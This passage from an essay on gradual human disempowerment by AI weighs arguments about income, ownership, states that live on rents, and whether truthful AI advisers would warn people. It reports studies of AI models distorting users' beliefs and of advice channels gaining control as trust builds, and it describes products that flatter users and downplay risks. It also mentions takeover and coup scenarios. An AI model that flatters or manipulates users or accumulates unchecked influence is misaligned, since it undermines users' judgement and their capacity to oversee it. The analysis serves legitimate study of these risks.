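Davidson doubts that people would lose economic power just because they lost their jobs. People own the companies, land and machines, so by default the income that AI generates would go to human owners. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the revenue to people. Barak thinks an underclass couldn't become permanent in a functioning democracy, because fear and dislike of AI unite voters across parties and faster growth would help pay for a larger safety net.

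Redistribution could prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it shifts the burden to the state. Citizens who depend on public payments need their government to keep acting in their interest even as it needs them less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (March 2026) compares such governments to states that live on oil revenue, and argues for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to help.

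The paper overstates its case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of the two Gulf monarchies. But that may make those monarchies a better warning, since they have shared a good deal of wealth with their citizens while giving them little political power. Norway is a more hopeful example, though it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government still relies on taxes from ordinary workers.

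Ownership may also protect people less than Davidson expects. Duvenaud gives the example of English aristocrats, who owned the land and had political connections but largely missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Suppose people start out owning the whole economy, which then doubles every year while their assets grow by 50% a year. After ten years they would be about 58 times richer but own less than 6% of the economy. They would be comfortable until they had to outbid the rest of the economy for land or energy.

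Davidson's main reply is that somebody has to own the rest. If alignment works, he expects a small group of people to keep control. He thinks a future where every human loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is little comfort to people outside that small group. Davidson agrees that markets and politics could concentrate power without anyone trying to seize it, which could still lead to lasting rule by a few people.

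In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects instead that gradual scenarios wrongly describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. These scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas real people organise, protest and change their minds, sometimes in response to a danger they only expect. He predicts major social conflict before or during the spread of advanced AI.

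This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but opposition doesn't guarantee a better outcome. Jedlička himself expects futures that branch, reverse or change suddenly, and some could look like Barak's hot mess. Duvenaud also expects resistance. He fears that governments facing millions of unemployed people who had become full-time activists would restrict civil liberties, because they would no longer need those people to travel freely to work.

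### Would aligned AI warn its users?

Davidson finds it hard to see how a few dozen leaders with truthful, superhuman advisers could all lose power by accident. Their advisers would tell them what was coming, and a group that small should be able to coordinate. Duvenaud calls good advice the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons it might not be enough. People can foresee a disaster, as many did before the First World War, and still fail to act together to stop it. Governments might also keep fully loyal AI for themselves and give citizens restricted versions that wouldn't help them organise against the state.

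Advice helps only if people want to hear it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more favourably than average. Such conversations also appeared to become more common in separate feedback data from late 2024 to late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why.

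The study measures risks to individuals within single conversations, so it can't show that citizens are losing political influence. It does support one step of the argument, that a company that trains AI to win immediate approval may make it a worse adviser. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured the more disempowering response.

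An AI adviser can also gain influence after its developer has tested it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a system that can only talk and concludes that it gains control as its user stops questioning its answers. Before release, testers may correctly find that no single answer could do much harm, but they can't measure the trust that a user will build up over the next thousand answers.

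Davidson describes a future that he finds more plausible than the one in the original argument. Hundreds of companies compete to sell AI, and most customers choose products that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Truthful systems remain available, but fewer and fewer people use them, and everyone else takes their warnings as insults. Leaders might still receive good advice, but voters would be less likely to demand that they follow it.

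### How long would people have to respond?

People have more chances to notice a gradual problem than a sudden takeover. Davidson argues that they will understand the problem better once it begins, will have strong reasons to fix it, and may have powerful AI to help. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work on it until later and focusing now on AI takeovers and coups, which may leave no time to respond.

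Barak is less confident that time will help. Governments responded to COVID-19 within weeks but have been slow to respond to climate change, which is gradual and politically contested. If AI causes diffuse harm while making most people richer, governments may respond more as they have to climate change.

Duvenaud thinks the most likely path is gradual disempowerment followed by a coup or some other rapid seizure of power. By then, people might have little connection to an automated army or government and little idea what either was doing.

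The deadline for changing course is therefore the point at which people lose the means to do so, which may come long before they feel any harm. A general strike is a powerful threat when people do most of the work, but it might barely interrupt production in a country where only 8% of adults had jobs. Wiblin describes an early project to track such losses, the Gradual Disempowerment Index. An index could help if governments agreed in advance what they would do when it fell, and if citizens could still make them do it.
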